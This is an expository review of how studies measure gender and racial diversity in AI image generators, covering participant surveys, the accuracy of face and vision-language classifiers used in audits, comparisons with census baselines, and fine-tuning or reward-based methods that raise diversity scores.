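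These discussions are good evidence of the kinds of mistakes that insiders notice, but not of how often generators make them. Each participant saw only about 20 images, and Qadri and colleagues state that the study is not a systematic evaluation. All the participants spoke English, and many probably came from the urban upper class. The images came from generators that are now several years old.

Members of a depicted group don't all agree with each other either. One Indian participant said that "there's no singular identity", and several objected that the images represented all of India with upper-caste North Indian culture. If an auditor asked only upper-caste Indians whether the dancers looked right, they might approve of pictures that a Dalit participant found one-sided.

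### What non-cisgender respondents wanted

Ungless and colleagues combined labels from outside observers with a survey and interviews. They studied *non-cisgender* people, their term for everyone who doesn't identify as a cisgender man or woman, including trans and non-binary people. They put identity terms into ten templates, such as "[term] person at a corporate event", and sent the prompts to three generators. Six labellers in Europe then described 984 of the images.

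The labellers recorded visible things, such as whether the picture contained a person, a flag, text or nudity, and how realistic it looked. They didn't have to guess anyone's gender. Two of them labelled the same 100 images, and their agreement averaged 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has a maximum of 1. They always agreed about whether a person was present, but their alpha for flags was only 0.56.

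About 28% of the images for non-binary terms contained text or symbols, and about 12% of the images for trans terms contained nudity. Both rates were significantly higher than those for plain terms such as "woman". For "two-spirit", an identity of some Indigenous people in North America, the generators often drew two people, apparently rendering "two" literally.

The researchers also noticed that the trans women in the pictures often had features that people usually regard as masculine. In examples from DALL-E 2 for "Transgender woman at a corporate event", every woman had a feature such as a muscular build or facial hair. Some trans women look like this, so no individual picture is inaccurate, but the set is stereotyped because it leaves out trans women who look different. Labellers who didn't know the prompt would probably call many of these figures men, and a diversity score would then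 count them as men.

For the survey, 35 non-cisgender people with some knowledge of AI answered questions about possible harms. About 71% were non-binary, and 33 of the 35 could imagine undesirable outcomes for people like them. They were most worried about marketing, education and art. They also rated seven ways in which a generator could respond to prompts with non-cisgender terms, from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 7 (extremely satisfied):

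| How the generator would respond | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Learn from more images of non-cisgender people | 5.3 |
| Stay as it is | 3.5 |
| Add a warning that the image might offend | 3.0 |
| Ignore the non-cisgender term but add a flag, pin or symbol | 2.8 |
| Ignore the non-cisgender term and explain why in a warning | 2.7 |
| Ignore all gender terms | 2.5 |
| Ignore the non-cisgender term | 2.0 |

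Respondents gave the lowest rating to the solution in which the generator ignores the word "non-binary". Many called this erasure, even though a real non-binary person could look exactly like the person the generator draws. They may care about how the generator treats the word as well as how the figure looks. Another possible explanation is that a generator that ignores the word will return its usual narrow range of people, who are mostly white and conventionally masculine or feminine.

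Some respondents pointed out problems with the most popular solution. Truly representative pictures are hard to collect, and a collection of labelled pictures of trans and non-binary people could be dangerous for the people shown. Respondents also worried that someone could use such data to build software that recognises trans people.

The survey mostly asked respondents about harms they could foresee, so it is better evidence of their concerns than of how they judge particular images. Thirty of the 35 respondents were white, and all but one lived in North America, Europe or Australia. The researchers also interviewed four people in depth, none of whom was a trans woman, although much of the most stereotyped output depicted trans women. The interviewees wanted generators to show the full range of gender expression around the world and wanted non-cisgender people to take part in every stage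 of development.

### Counting non-binary people

The labels in these studies can't count non-binary people. Naik and Nushi offered only "male" and "female". Böckling and colleagues' "unknown" label included figures in surgical masks and space helmets. Kwon and colleagues had an "undefined" label, which was given to half of the 16 "grotesque" figures generated from a prompt that mentioned ugliness. A generator could therefore raise its share of "undefined" people by producing more grotesque figures.

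Fraser and colleagues' label "gender neutral" is better because it describes an appearance and excludes figures whose faces are hidden, but it does not mean "non-binary". Suppose that 10 of a town's 1,000 residents are non-binary, and that viewers would call 3 of them gender neutral, along with 2% of the other residents, or about 20 people. Fewer than one in seven of the people labelled gender neutral would be non-binary, and 7 of the 10 non-binary residents would not be given the label.

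This also makes "gender neutral" a poor target. If a generator produces 100 portraits for "a non-binary person" that reproduce the range of looks in the town, viewers will call 30 of them gender neutral. If it gives everyone short hair, a smooth jaw and a loose shirt, viewers may call all 100 gender neutral. The second set would score higher on that label, although it shows only one way to be non-binary. The conformity objection is strongest here, because the look that raises the score isn't typical of the group.

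Adding a "nonbinary" category doesn't solve the problem. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) describes a test in which a model that answers questions about pictures could label each figure "female", "male", "nonbinary" or "unclear/cannot tell". It labeled 332 of 5,675,715 figures "nonbinary", about one in 17,000, which the researchers considered too few for a meaningful analysis. The generators may have rarely drawn people who looked androgynous, or the model may have rarely used the label even when they did. Either way, the count doesn't measure how many of the figures are non-binary.

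The researchers also inspected a sample of the 302,829 images in which the model had detected nobody with a recognisable gender, to see whether any showed non-binary people. They found people in shadow, tiny or blurred people, body parts, infants and non-human creatures. Reporting such images as "not male or female" would give a very misleading impression of diversity.

A generator can show that a person is non-binary by adding a sign, such as a flag or a pin. Some of Ungless and colleagues' respondents saw potential in this because a person's looks would no longer have to express their identity. Others called it a "cop out" or thought that a visible mark would stigmatise people, and the average rating of 2.8 suggests that most disliked it. Labellers could count pins very reliably, so they could agree closely on a label that depends on a kind of picture many members of the group reject.

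A text can state a person's identity without any visible sign and still stereotype them. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), participants who weren't cisgender judged texts that ChatGPT had written about non-binary people, women, men and people of unspecified gender. They found the texts about non-binary people condescending and stereotypical. Other participants complained that these texts reduced a person's identity to a struggle with gender. An auditor who counts non-binary characters from their captions therefore also has to check whether they all have the same story.

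Asking non-binary people about a whole set of images would be more informative than labelling each figure. They could say whether 100 portraits generated for "a non-binary person" resemble the range of people they know, which no individual portrait can show. Their answers would vary, so it would help to report how much they disagreed instead of giving a single verdict.

Even this method wouldn't settle what to do with a prompt like "a doctor", which doesn't mention gender. Some non-binary participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* liked the neutrality of ChatGPT's texts about an unspecified "person", while others thought it left non-binary people out. One said of such a text, "It could have written this story about the non-binary person." People could disagree in the same way about 100 generated images of doctors without captions.

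## Tests of automatic classifiers and the audits that rely on them

Labelling tens of thousands of generated faces by hand is slow and expensive, so most large audits use software instead. The resulting scores reflect what viewers see only if the software classifies faces roughly as viewers do.

### How a classifier arrives at a label

Many audits use two free programs, FairFace and DeepFace. FairFace detects the face and crops the picture to it. A neural network then estimates a probability for each gender, race and age group, and the most probable group in each category becomes the label. DeepFace is a package of similar tools with six race categories.

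Both classifiers were trained on photographs of real people that strangers had labelled, so they reproduce strangers' judgements, which is what an auditor of generated images of people wants.

CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, so it has no fixed list of groups. The auditor writes a sentence for each group, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and the label is the one that CLIP scores as the better match for the picture. Vision-language models such as BLIP-2 and Gemini answer a written question about the picture.

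FairFace uses the face and some of the hair, while CLIP and the vision-language models often receive the whole picture, so a suit or a kitchen can affect their labels. FairFace gives no label if it can't find a face, but plain CLIP will label even an empty room male or female, because it picks whichever of the two sentences fits better.

### Taking the prompt as the right answer

In its classifier test, *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* treats the race and gender named in the prompt as the correct answer. The researchers asked two generators, FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, for groups of two to four people of the same race and gender, covering every combination of four races (White, Black, Asian and Indian) and two genders. They kept only images in which a face detector found exactly the requested number of faces, which left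 1,832 faces.

| Classifier | Race matches the prompt | No usable race label | Gender matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 2.5% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 0% | 99.9% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 7.5% | 92.7% |

A race label was unusable if the classifier chose a group outside the four, such as Latino or Middle Eastern. The three classifiers agreed closely with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.94 for both race and gender).

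The researchers call the prompted labels "known-correct", but the test is partly circular. Suppose that a generator gives every "Indian woman" long dark hair, a bindi and gold earrings. A classifier that relies on those features will label every face correctly. If the developer then improves the generator so that it draws Indian women with a realistic range of appearances, the classifier will label some of them Latina or Middle Eastern. Its accuracy will fall, although the classifier hasn't changed and the images are better. The test therefore measures whether the generator draws each group with the features that the classifier uses to identify it.

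The classifiers and the image generators probably share some biases, since both learned from large collections of pictures that people had captioned or labelled. CLIP's connection to the generators is even closer. Both generators use parts of CLIP to interpret the prompt, so when CLIP labels the resulting faces, it is checking pictures it helped produce.

Comparing the classifiers is more informative than the accuracy figures alone, because all three labelled the same faces and a generator that ignored the prompt would have lowered every score. FairFace and CLIP matched the prompted gender on over 99% of the faces, so nearly all of DeepFace's gender errors came from the classifier rather than the generator.

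These faces were probably also easier to classify than those in an audit, because naming a group in the prompt can make the generated person's group more obvious. An auditor who prompts for "a doctor" has to label whatever ambiguous faces come out. The researchers also left out Latino and Middle Eastern people because earlier studies had found that classifiers often confuse them with other groups.

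Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, had similar trouble with these categories. They tested FairFace on a collection of real portraits, where it got 97% of genders and 90% of races right but did much worse on Latino and Indian faces. They then showed faces to 19 people, who identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. Wei and colleagues attributed the difficulty to judging these groups by sight rather than to FairFace, and merged the three into "Others". This makes the labels more reliable but hides any shift among the three groups.

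### Seven detectors and two human annotators

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, avoided the circularity by having people label gender in the images. Three generators each produced 20 images for each of 100 prompts, such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer", for a total of 6,000. Two annotators independently labelled every image, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, and then discussed their disagreements.

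Lyu and colleagues compared these labels with the results of seven automatic detectors, each consisting of a classifier and, in some cases, a rule for leaving out unsuitable images. Their bias score is the parity gap for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Calculated from the human labels, the score was 0.752 for the generator SDXL, 0.730 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.631 for Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0.

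| Detector | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly | Clear images kept | Score for Dreamlike (human labels: 0.631) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.2% | 97.5% | 100% | 0.600 |
| CLIP-Prob | 94.3% | 99.7% | 19.1% | 0.801 |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 37.4% | 96.5% | 66.2% | 0.718 |
| BLIP-2 | 88.3% | 98.8% | 63.7% | 0.662 |
| Face++ | 77.1% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 0.594 |
| MiVOLO | 81.4% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 0.613 |
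| FairFace | 88.3% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.596 |

"Clear images" are those in which the annotators could determine a gender. All seven detectors did better on men than on women, by margins ranging from about 5 percentage points for CLIP-Prob to 59 for CLIP-Uncertain.

CLIP-Prob has the most accurate labels but the least accurate bias score. It overestimated Dreamlike's bias by 26.95% and ranked Dreamlike as more biased than Stable Diffusion 3, although Dreamlike was the least biased of the three models according to the human labels. CLIP-Prob's labels are accurate because it discards every image on which CLIP is less than 90% confident and labels only the easy ones. In this test, it discarded four out of five clear images.

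Some of the overestimate probably comes from the small number of images left. Even a balanced generator has an average gap of about 0.38 in batches of four images, compared with 0.18 in batches of 20, so a detector that keeps only four of 20 images will make such a generator look biased.

MiVOLO's overall score for SDXL was almost exactly right (0.759 compared with 0.752), but its estimates of the share of men for individual prompts were off by about 8 percentage points on average. An auditor could trust it to describe the generator as a whole but should be careful about quoting its figure for a single prompt, such as the one for dentists.

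Lyu and colleagues also built their own detector, which leaves out images with no clear face or with several prominent people, crops the rest to the main figure and uses CLIP to label the gender. Its scores were within 1.23% of the human scores for all three generators. But they designed it after studying the other detectors' mistakes on the same 6,000 images, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

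### Images without an answer

The annotators could not determine a gender in 12.48% of the images (7% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 18% for SDXL). Lyu and colleagues call these images low-quality and give examples with no person, several people, or someone seen from behind. But the category also includes images on which the two annotators still disagreed after discussion, so an image of a doctor who looks androgynous could be grouped with images that show no person.

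Most audits leave such images out, and this changes the score. For SDXL, the annotators labelled 68.8% of the images male and 12.9% female, and were undecided about 18.3%. If we pool all the prompts, the result depends heavily on what happens to the undecided images:

| Treatment of undecided images | Share of women | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 15.8% | 0.68 |
| Split them evenly | 22.1% | 0.56 |
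| Count them all as men | 12.9% | 0.74 |
| Count them all as women | 31.2% | 0.38 |

Plain CLIP gives every image a label, so it labelled all of these images male or female. This is one reason its score for SDXL was too low.

Auditors are clearly right to leave out pictures without people, but leaving out a person removes androgynous figures from the count and can also distort the shares of women and men. For example, if a generator draws equal numbers of male and female surgeons but puts masks on most of the men, an auditor who discards the masked faces will be left with mostly women.

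Discarding images could affect comparisons between emotions. Wei and colleagues found that several generators, when asked for a fearful person, often drew someone covering their face with both hands. They discarded those images and generated new ones until they had 1,000 usable faces, so their results for fear cover only people whose faces are visible. Auditors can reveal such gaps by reporting how many images they excluded for each prompt and why.

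### When wrong labels give the right total

Suppose that viewers would call 30 of 100 generated doctors women and the other 70 men. A classifier labels 90% of the women and 95% of the men correctly. It then finds 27 of the 30 women, and adds 3.5 men whom it mistakes for women:

0.90 × 30 + 0.05 × 70 = 27 + 3.5 = 30.5

About 6.5 labels are wrong (3 women and 3.5 men), but the two kinds of error nearly cancel, so the total is off by only half a doctor.

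If these were photographs of 100 real doctors, the software would have wronged six or seven people by misgendering them, even though its total was correct. Misgendering a generated doctor wrongs nobody, and a diversity score uses only the total. An auditor of generated images can therefore accept a classifier that would be unacceptable for sorting real people.

But the cancellation depends on the mix of images. Write p for the share of women whom viewers would see, s for the share of those women whom the classifier labels correctly, and t for the same share among men. The classifier's share of women is

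m = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

With s = 0.90 and t = 0.95, the errors cancel exactly when a third of the doctors are women. Elsewhere they don't:

| Women whom viewers would see | Women whom the classifier counts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 13.5 |
| 30 | 30.5 |
| 50 | 47.5 |
| 80 | 73 |

The classifier makes batches of nearly all men or nearly all women look more mixed than they are, and it shrinks differences between generators. If one generator's share of women is 20 percentage points higher than another's, the measured difference will be 17 points.

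Fewer errors don't guarantee a more accurate count either. In Lyu and colleagues' test, FairFace classified about 88% of women and 99% of men correctly. At those rates, only 4.4 of the 100 labels would be wrong, but the count would be 27.4 women instead of 30. The classifier in the invented example makes more mistakes but gets closer to 30 because its mistakes are more evenly divided between women and men.

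An auditor who knows s and t can correct the result by solving the equation for p:

p = (m − (1 − t)) / (s + t − 1)

For the doctors this gives (0.305 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.30, the right share. The correction works only if the error rates apply to the images being audited, so the auditor needs human labels for a sample of those images that includes enough women and men. If the classifier recognises 95% of women who are nurses but only 60% of women in firefighters' helmets, using a single error rate for both jobs will give the wrong share for each.

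When a group is rare in the images, even a low error rate can make a large share of its labels wrong. In the audit by Mucher and colleagues, Gemini labelled 172 of about 15,000 images from Google's Imagen 4 Fast as Black. If Gemini had mistakenly labelled 0.5% of the other images as Black, about 74 of the 172 labels would be wrong.

Errors also stop cancelling out when the auditor uses the labels for more than counting. Mucher and colleagues measured skin tone and facial similarity among the people Gemini labelled Black. A person wrongly included in that group changes both results, even if someone else was wrongly left out and the total is correct.

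### Gender in recent audits

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) asked whether later versions of Stable Diffusion show women more often than earlier ones. They tested four versions on 20 occupations, with five wordings per occupation and 20 images per wording. They used DeepFace to label all 8,000 images.

The share of men was 77.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 77.3% for 2.1, 81.0% for SDXL and 70.1% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. On average, women's share was 20 to 31 percentage points lower than in US labour statistics, depending on the version. Women made up 48% of real scientists but only 1% to 18% of generated ones. Even in ten occupations that have historically employed mostly women, such as nursing and hairdressing, DeepFace labelled 57.6% of the images male.

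To check DeepFace, one of the two researchers looked at 50 images and agreed with 48 of the labels. Gupta and Brown acknowledge that the sample was small and had only one reviewer. With 50 images, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to over 99%. If the sample resembled the whole set, it also contained only about a dozen women, too few to estimate how often DeepFace mistakes women for men.

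Gupta and Brown argue that only an implausibly large error could explain the male majority. That is right for the overall figure of 76.4% men, since DeepFace would have to label more than half of the women as men to get that figure from a balanced set. The argument is less convincing for the historically female occupations, where labelling a little over 15% of the women as men, with no errors on men, would be enough to explain the majority.

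An error of that size is plausible. In the test with prompted groups, DeepFace mislabelled the gender of about 7% of faces. If half the faces were women's and every error was a woman labelled male, it mislabelled about 15% of the women. Face++ mislabelled 23% of the women in Lyu and colleagues' test. So the finding that these generators draw too few women is well supported, but it remains uncertain whether they draw mostly men in the historically female occupations.

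Gupta and Brown report that DeepFace detected a face in every image, but they had turned off the setting that makes it reject images in which it finds no face. Some of their images probably had no usable face, since Lyu and colleagues' annotators couldn't determine a gender in 18% of their own images from SDXL, a generator that both studies used.

Balestri also used DeepFace to classify people in images that Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 produced from neutral prompts. DeepFace labelled 93.7% of the people in Gemini's images female, compared with 29.4% in GPT's. For GPT, it labelled 99.2% of people male when the prompt was "a human being", but 72.5% female when the prompt was "someone".

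These differences are far too large for ordinary classifier errors to explain. Pooling the two sets can hide them. Together the sets contain 61.5% women, which looks like a mild imbalance, although one generator draws almost only women and the other mostly men.

Wei and colleagues studied whether naming an emotion in the prompt changes who appears in the picture. They prompted eight generators, four from Western and four from Chinese developers, for a portrait of a person, naming either no emotion or one of six (happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted, fearful). FairFace labelled 1,000 faces per generator and condition, 56,000 in all. The four negative emotions consistently raised the share of men. When the prompt said "disgusted", software that rates attractiveness put 46% of the faces in its lowest category, compared with 3.4% when the prompt named no emotion.

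Wei and colleagues tested whether FairFace mistakes angry women for men by naming both the emotion and the group in the prompt. FairFace correctly classified at least 97% of the people of each gender. But this check has the same weakness as the other tests with prompted groups. A generator asked for "an angry woman" will probably draw a clearly feminine face, while one asked for "an angry person" can draw a face that looks male only because of the scowl.

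If a classifier labels a scowling person a man and viewers also see a man, the label correctly records what they see. But it would be wrong to conclude that the generator chose a different kind of person to depict anger, because viewers might have seen the same face as a woman's if its expression had been neutral.

### Race in recent audits

Mucher and colleagues compared generated images with US census data. In Imagen 4 Fast's images, the share of people whom Gemini labelled Black was below the census figure for every prompt where that figure was above 5%. The largest shortfalls were for places and surnames where more than 40% of the real people are Black.

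Mucher and colleagues checked Gemini more thoroughly than Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace. On 300 images, Gemini's average kappa with the two human labellers was 0.715, not far below the 0.786 between the labellers. But agreement among all three was only 0.463 for the Hispanic category, and Gemini tended to choose "Hispanic" for people whom the human labellers called White. The surplus of Hispanic people in Imagen's images for place names may therefore come partly from Gemini's labelling, and Mucher and colleagues describe the Hispanic results as especially unreliable.

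The same audit shows that a generator can look worst on one measure of diversity and best on another, which is a good reason not to rely on labels alone. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from the census, but it also produced the widest range of skin tones and the darkest average tone. In all three generators, the people labelled Black resembled each other more than the people in other groups did.

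In Balestri's results, DeepFace labelled about 96% of the people in GPT's pictures White, and about the same share in Gemini's, so the two generators score almost identically on race. But measured skin tones were lighter and more uniform in GPT's pictures. Make-up may explain part of this difference, because Gemini's pictures showed mostly women, and both generators often showed women wearing blush, which changes measured skin colour.

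Wei and colleagues found that when the prompt named no emotion, three of the eight generators they tested produced over 80% White faces. They estimate that White people make up about 11% of the world's population. Young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces on average, compared with the 5.3% obtained by multiplying the world shares of young, female and Black people.

Some of this follows from the separate shares, since a generator that produces hardly any Black people will also produce hardly any young Black women. But 13.9% of the people Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced were Black, 17.2% were women and nearly all were young. If these attributes were independent, about 23 of its 1,000 faces would be young Black women, but FairFace classified only 6 that way. FLUX had 19, compared with an expected 25, a difference small enough to be chance.

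All four teams qualify what their labels mean. Gupta and Brown treat them as a proxy for perceived gender presentation, not self-identified gender. Balestri calls them "consistent proxies", not ground truth. Wei and colleagues say they measure how gender is "visually encoded in model outputs", and Mucher and colleagues write that race has "no possible ground truth especially for artificially generated images". Balestri's word "consistent" is a claim about reliability. Reliable labels help in comparing two generators, provided that DeepFace makes the same errors on both, but reliability doesn't show that the labels match what viewers see.

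### Comparing perceived race with a census

This caution is hard to maintain once an audit compares its labels with population statistics. Census shares are based on what people report about themselves, while the audit's labels are based on appearance. Even a generator that copied a population perfectly could therefore fail to match those shares, as in the invented example of the city's nurses.

The survey categories also differ from Gemini's. US surveys have traditionally asked about Hispanic origin separately from race, and people can report more than one race, whereas Gemini had to put each generated person in exactly one group. To compare the two, Mucher and colleagues treat "Hispanic" as a category alongside White, Black and Asian, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Someone who is both Black and Hispanic then has to count as one or the other, and the rule used for survey responses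 may put that person in a different group than Gemini would based on an image.

A comparison with the whole world is harder still, because no global statistics on race exist. Wei and colleagues built their own by assigning a race category to each region. Europe and Northern America count as White, Sub-Saharan Africa as Black, Eastern and South-Eastern Asia as Asian, and everyone else as "Others". They adjusted this with census figures for countries such as the United States and Canada, but a Black resident of France still counts as White. The baseline therefore mostly reflects where people live, not their self-reported or perceived race.

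A mismatch of a few percentage points can't explain the largest findings, such as some generators producing over 80% White faces when the baseline is 11%, or Imagen drawing 172 Black people in 15,000 images. It matters more for small differences. If an audit reports that a generator falls 3 percentage points short of the Hispanic share in the census, the generator may have no shortfall.

For gender, the choice of workforce statistic can matter more than this mismatch. Gupta and Brown compared generated cleaners with a workforce figure of 46% female, an average of the figures for janitors (about 29%) and housekeeping cleaners (about 89%). DeepFace labelled 8% to 20% of the generated cleaners female. That is below all three figures, but the size of the gap depends on which kind of cleaner the prompt should refer to.

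A fairer target would come from photographs of the real population, labelled in the same way as the generated images. If Gemini labelled 17% of a representative set of nurses' portraits Hispanic, a generator that reproduced those nurses should be expected to score 17% rather than the census figure. The classifier's errors and biases would affect both sets of labels similarly, as long as it handled photographs and generated images alike. The drawback is that such a study would classify real people, so it would need their consent, and it would make sense to publish only the totals.

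## What happens when images are optimised for a score

An audit scores pictures that a generator would have made anyway. If the score is slightly higher for women with long hair, the auditor may never notice, because nobody selected the pictures for their scores. Training a generator on the score over thousands of pictures makes high-scoring pictures more likely, so a small bias in the score can become obvious in the pictures. Optimisation therefore shows what a diversity score rewards more clearly than an audit does.

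A score can rise whether or not the pictures become more stereotyped. A generator that used to draw 3 Black doctors in 100 could reach 20 by drawing more people with the same range of looks, or by drawing nearly the same man 20 times. To tell which happened, researchers have to compare how varied the people within each group look before and after training.

### Training on balanced pictures

The earliest attempts didn't use a score during training. In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023) combined 57 ethnicities and 170 professions with different ages and genders into about 89,000 prompts, and had SDXL draw a picture for each. They then used these pictures to fine-tune, or further train, both SDXL itself and an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

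To test the result, the researchers used 340 prompts that named no gender or ethnicity and had the question-answering model BLIP-2 label the pictures. The share of women in Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures rose from 31% to 61% when the training prompts left out gender and ethnicity, and to 47% when the training prompts included them. With SDXL, the share rose less, from 32% to 38% at most.

Esposito and colleagues scored the shares by disparate impact, which here is the share of women divided by the share of men. A generator passes if the ratio is at least 0.8. The version with 61% women passes with a ratio of 1.57, but it would fail if the men's share were divided by the women's, which gives 0.64. The test can therefore detect underrepresentation only in the group that the researchers expected to be underrepresented.

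The researchers also tested how closely a generator copies the mix of skin tones in its training pictures. After training on 11,900 pictures of dark-skinned people, Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave 81% of the people in its pictures dark skin. After training on 35,600 pictures split equally between light, medium and dark skin tones, it gave 39% light skin, 26% medium and 34% dark. These percentages are rough because BLIP-2 labelled skin tone in both the training pictures and the results, and its labels matched the researchers' own only 63.4% of the time.

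A generator can learn stereotypes from a balanced training set. The prompts offered two kinds of clothing, "wearing work clothes" and "wearing ethnic clothes", so some of the people added for balance probably wore traditional dress. The training images also came from SDXL, so if SDXL drew people of some ethnicity in only one way, the fine-tuned generators learned to do the same. Esposito and colleagues checked face quality, realism and fit to the prompt, none of which would reveal such stereotypes.

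*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* introduces SDXL-Inc, a system made up of 12 fine-tuned versions of SDXL, one for each combination of six races and two genders. The researchers fine-tuned each version on images that SDXL had generated for prompts naming that combination. SDXL-Inc picks one of the 12 at random whenever a user asks for a person, so balance is almost automatic. For "a photo of a person", it produced almost equal shares of all six races and of men and women. But each version learned what a group looks like from SDXL, which had generated Middle Eastern men almost exclusively with beards and brown skin.

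### Balance without variety

The same researchers treated this sameness as a separate problem with its own remedy. They measured how closely pictures of people of the same race resemble each other, on a scale with a maximum of 1. SDXL's pictures averaged 0.61 for Middle Eastern people and 0.54 for Latino people.

Fine-tuning SDXL on 70,000 photographs of real faces produced a generator, SDXL-Div, that drew more varied people of every race. The averages fell to 0.41 for Middle Eastern people and 0.39 for Latino people. So fine-tuning these generators on photographs can reduce sameness within groups.

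The photographs had no race labels, so the researchers used their own classifier to add them. If the classifier labelled a Middle Eastern man as White, SDXL-Div would have been trained on his photograph as an example of a White person. The new variety may therefore still be limited to people whom the classifier recognises. The main comparison is between SDXL and SDXL-Div, so it doesn't show whether balancing the groups, as SDXL-Inc does, made the people in each group more or less alike.

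A survey experiment in the same study suggests that seeing similar pictures of a group affects what people believe about it. Participants saw six pictures of Middle Eastern men, either all with beards or with varied facial hair, and then estimated what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. Compared with people who had seen no pictures, those who saw the bearded set gave more biased estimates, by the researchers' standard, and those who saw the varied set gave less biased ones. A similar experiment with women and headcovers had the same result.

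All six men were Middle Eastern in both versions, so a race score would be the same for both sets. The result supports the earlier worry that narrow depictions can narrow viewers' expectations, although the experiment measured beliefs only right after participants saw the pictures. The researchers also asked participants to describe each man's facial hair, which probably drew more attention to the beards than ordinary browsing would.

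Mucher and colleagues used a different measure, the *homogeneity gap*, which is the average similarity between pictures within a group minus their average similarity to pictures of other groups. They calculated it once with CLIP, which responds to the whole picture, and once with a face-recognition model. In Imagen 4 Fast's pictures, the gap for people labelled Asian was 0.106 with CLIP and 0.083 with the face model, which suggests that the style of the pictures was more uniform than the faces.

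In Flux Schnell's pictures, the gap in faces was 0.110 for people labelled Black. Prompts with particular surnames gave even larger gaps in Imagen's pictures, such as 0.239 for Nguyen and 0.237 for Kim. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo's pictures also showed sameness among people labelled White, with a gap of 0.107, compared with 0.065 for people labelled Asian.

Imagen's figures with the darkest skin had an average face similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for figures with somewhat lighter skin, but the darkest group had only 40 figures. The face model could also cause part of such differences if it is worse at telling some groups' faces apart. Running it on photographs of real people from the same groups would show how large a gap to expect from ordinary resemblance.

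Mucher and colleagues measured the generators as released, without training them. They found sameness without any known attempt to raise a diversity score, so finding it after such training doesn't by itself show that the training caused it.

### Rewarding the clearest example of each group

Later methods train directly on a score, usually through *reinforcement learning*. The generator produces pictures, a program scores them, and training makes pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is a problem for diversity because one picture of one doctor can't be diverse. A classifier's race probabilities also add up to 1 for every picture, so their sum can't favour any group.

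Onoda and colleagues, who published their method in July 2026, solve this by scoring a set of pictures together. For each group, they take the highest probability that any picture in the set receives, and then they add up these maxima:

G(S) = Σ max p(g | x)

Here the sum runs over the groups g, and the maximum over the pictures x in the set S. With five races, the score approaches 5 when, for each race, the set has a picture that the classifier assigns to that race with high confidence. The method is called multi-axis Max@K because it takes a separate maximum for each group over a set of K pictures.

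To see why this raises the share of rare groups, suppose each picture clearly belongs to one group and a set contains five pictures. A group with a 3% share appears in 14.1% of such sets. If its share rises to 4%, it appears in 18.5%, a gain of more than 4 percentage points. If a group's share rises from 57% to 58%, the percentage of sets it appears in grows by less than 0.2 points. The score therefore rises fastest when the generator draws more people from rare groups, and it is highest when all groups have equal shares.

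Training also requires a rule for giving each picture credit. In the simplest version, a picture's credit for a group is the amount by which the group's maximum probability would fall without it. If three pictures of doctors have probabilities of 0.90, 0.55 and 0.10 for "Black", removing the first would lower the maximum from 0.90 to 0.55, so it gets a credit of 0.35. The second gets no credit, even though a simple count would include the first two as Black doctors.

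Onoda and colleagues use a gentler version. The generator draws 16 pictures per prompt, and for the five races the training compares each picture with every possible set of four others. The second-clearest picture gets credit whenever the clearest one isn't among the four, which happens in 73% of the comparisons. The eighth-clearest gets credit in only 5%. The reward still favours the clearest examples, as the researchers intended, because they want the generator to produce "at least one clear example" of each category.

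### What CLIP rewards as a clear example

The probabilities come from CLIP. Onoda and colleagues wrote six to eight descriptions for each race, such as "a photo of an African American person", and averaged them into one reference point per race. CLIP compares each picture with the five reference points, and a formula turns the similarities into probabilities. Gender works the same way, with one description each for male and female. Multiplying the race and gender probabilities gives ten combined categories, such as "Black woman". Onoda and colleagues chose CLIP because the pictures generated during training are rough, and face detectors often find no face in them.

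Some of the descriptions specify a particular look, which builds an expected appearance into the reward. One of the eight for "Black" is "a portrait of a dark-skinned Black person", and one of the eight for "White" mentions "a light-skinned European person". A Black figure with light skin will probably match the "Black" reference point less well than a darker figure would, and so earn a lower reward.

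They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,080 prompts for a person's face in various styles and settings, then tested it on 200 occupations it hadn't seen in training, generating 16 pictures for each. Because a generator can learn to make pictures that score well only with CLIP, two evaluators not used in training also labelled the pictures: FairFace and Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, such as whether the person appears Black. The table shows the Fairness Score, on which 1 means equal shares.

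| Evaluator | Five races, before | Five races, after | Race and gender, before | Race and gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (used in training) | 0.423 | 0.659 | 0.487 | 0.718 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.286 | 0.644 | 0.424 | 0.781 |
| FairFace | 0.494 | 0.771 | 0.530 | 0.746 |

Scores improved greatly on all three evaluators, so the training did more than exploit quirks of CLIP. The FairFace race score of a second generator, FLUX.1-dev, improved from 0.387 to 0.581 after training on fewer pictures.

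The shares were still far from equal. In one training run, the share of people FairFace labelled White fell from 57% to 27%, while the Black share rose only from 3% to 8%. The Latino share, already 24%, rose to 31%. Part of the reason may be that CLIP often labels White people as Latino, as it did with 212 of 500 White faces in the researchers' test on photographs. The score may therefore have counted some White-looking figures as Latino.

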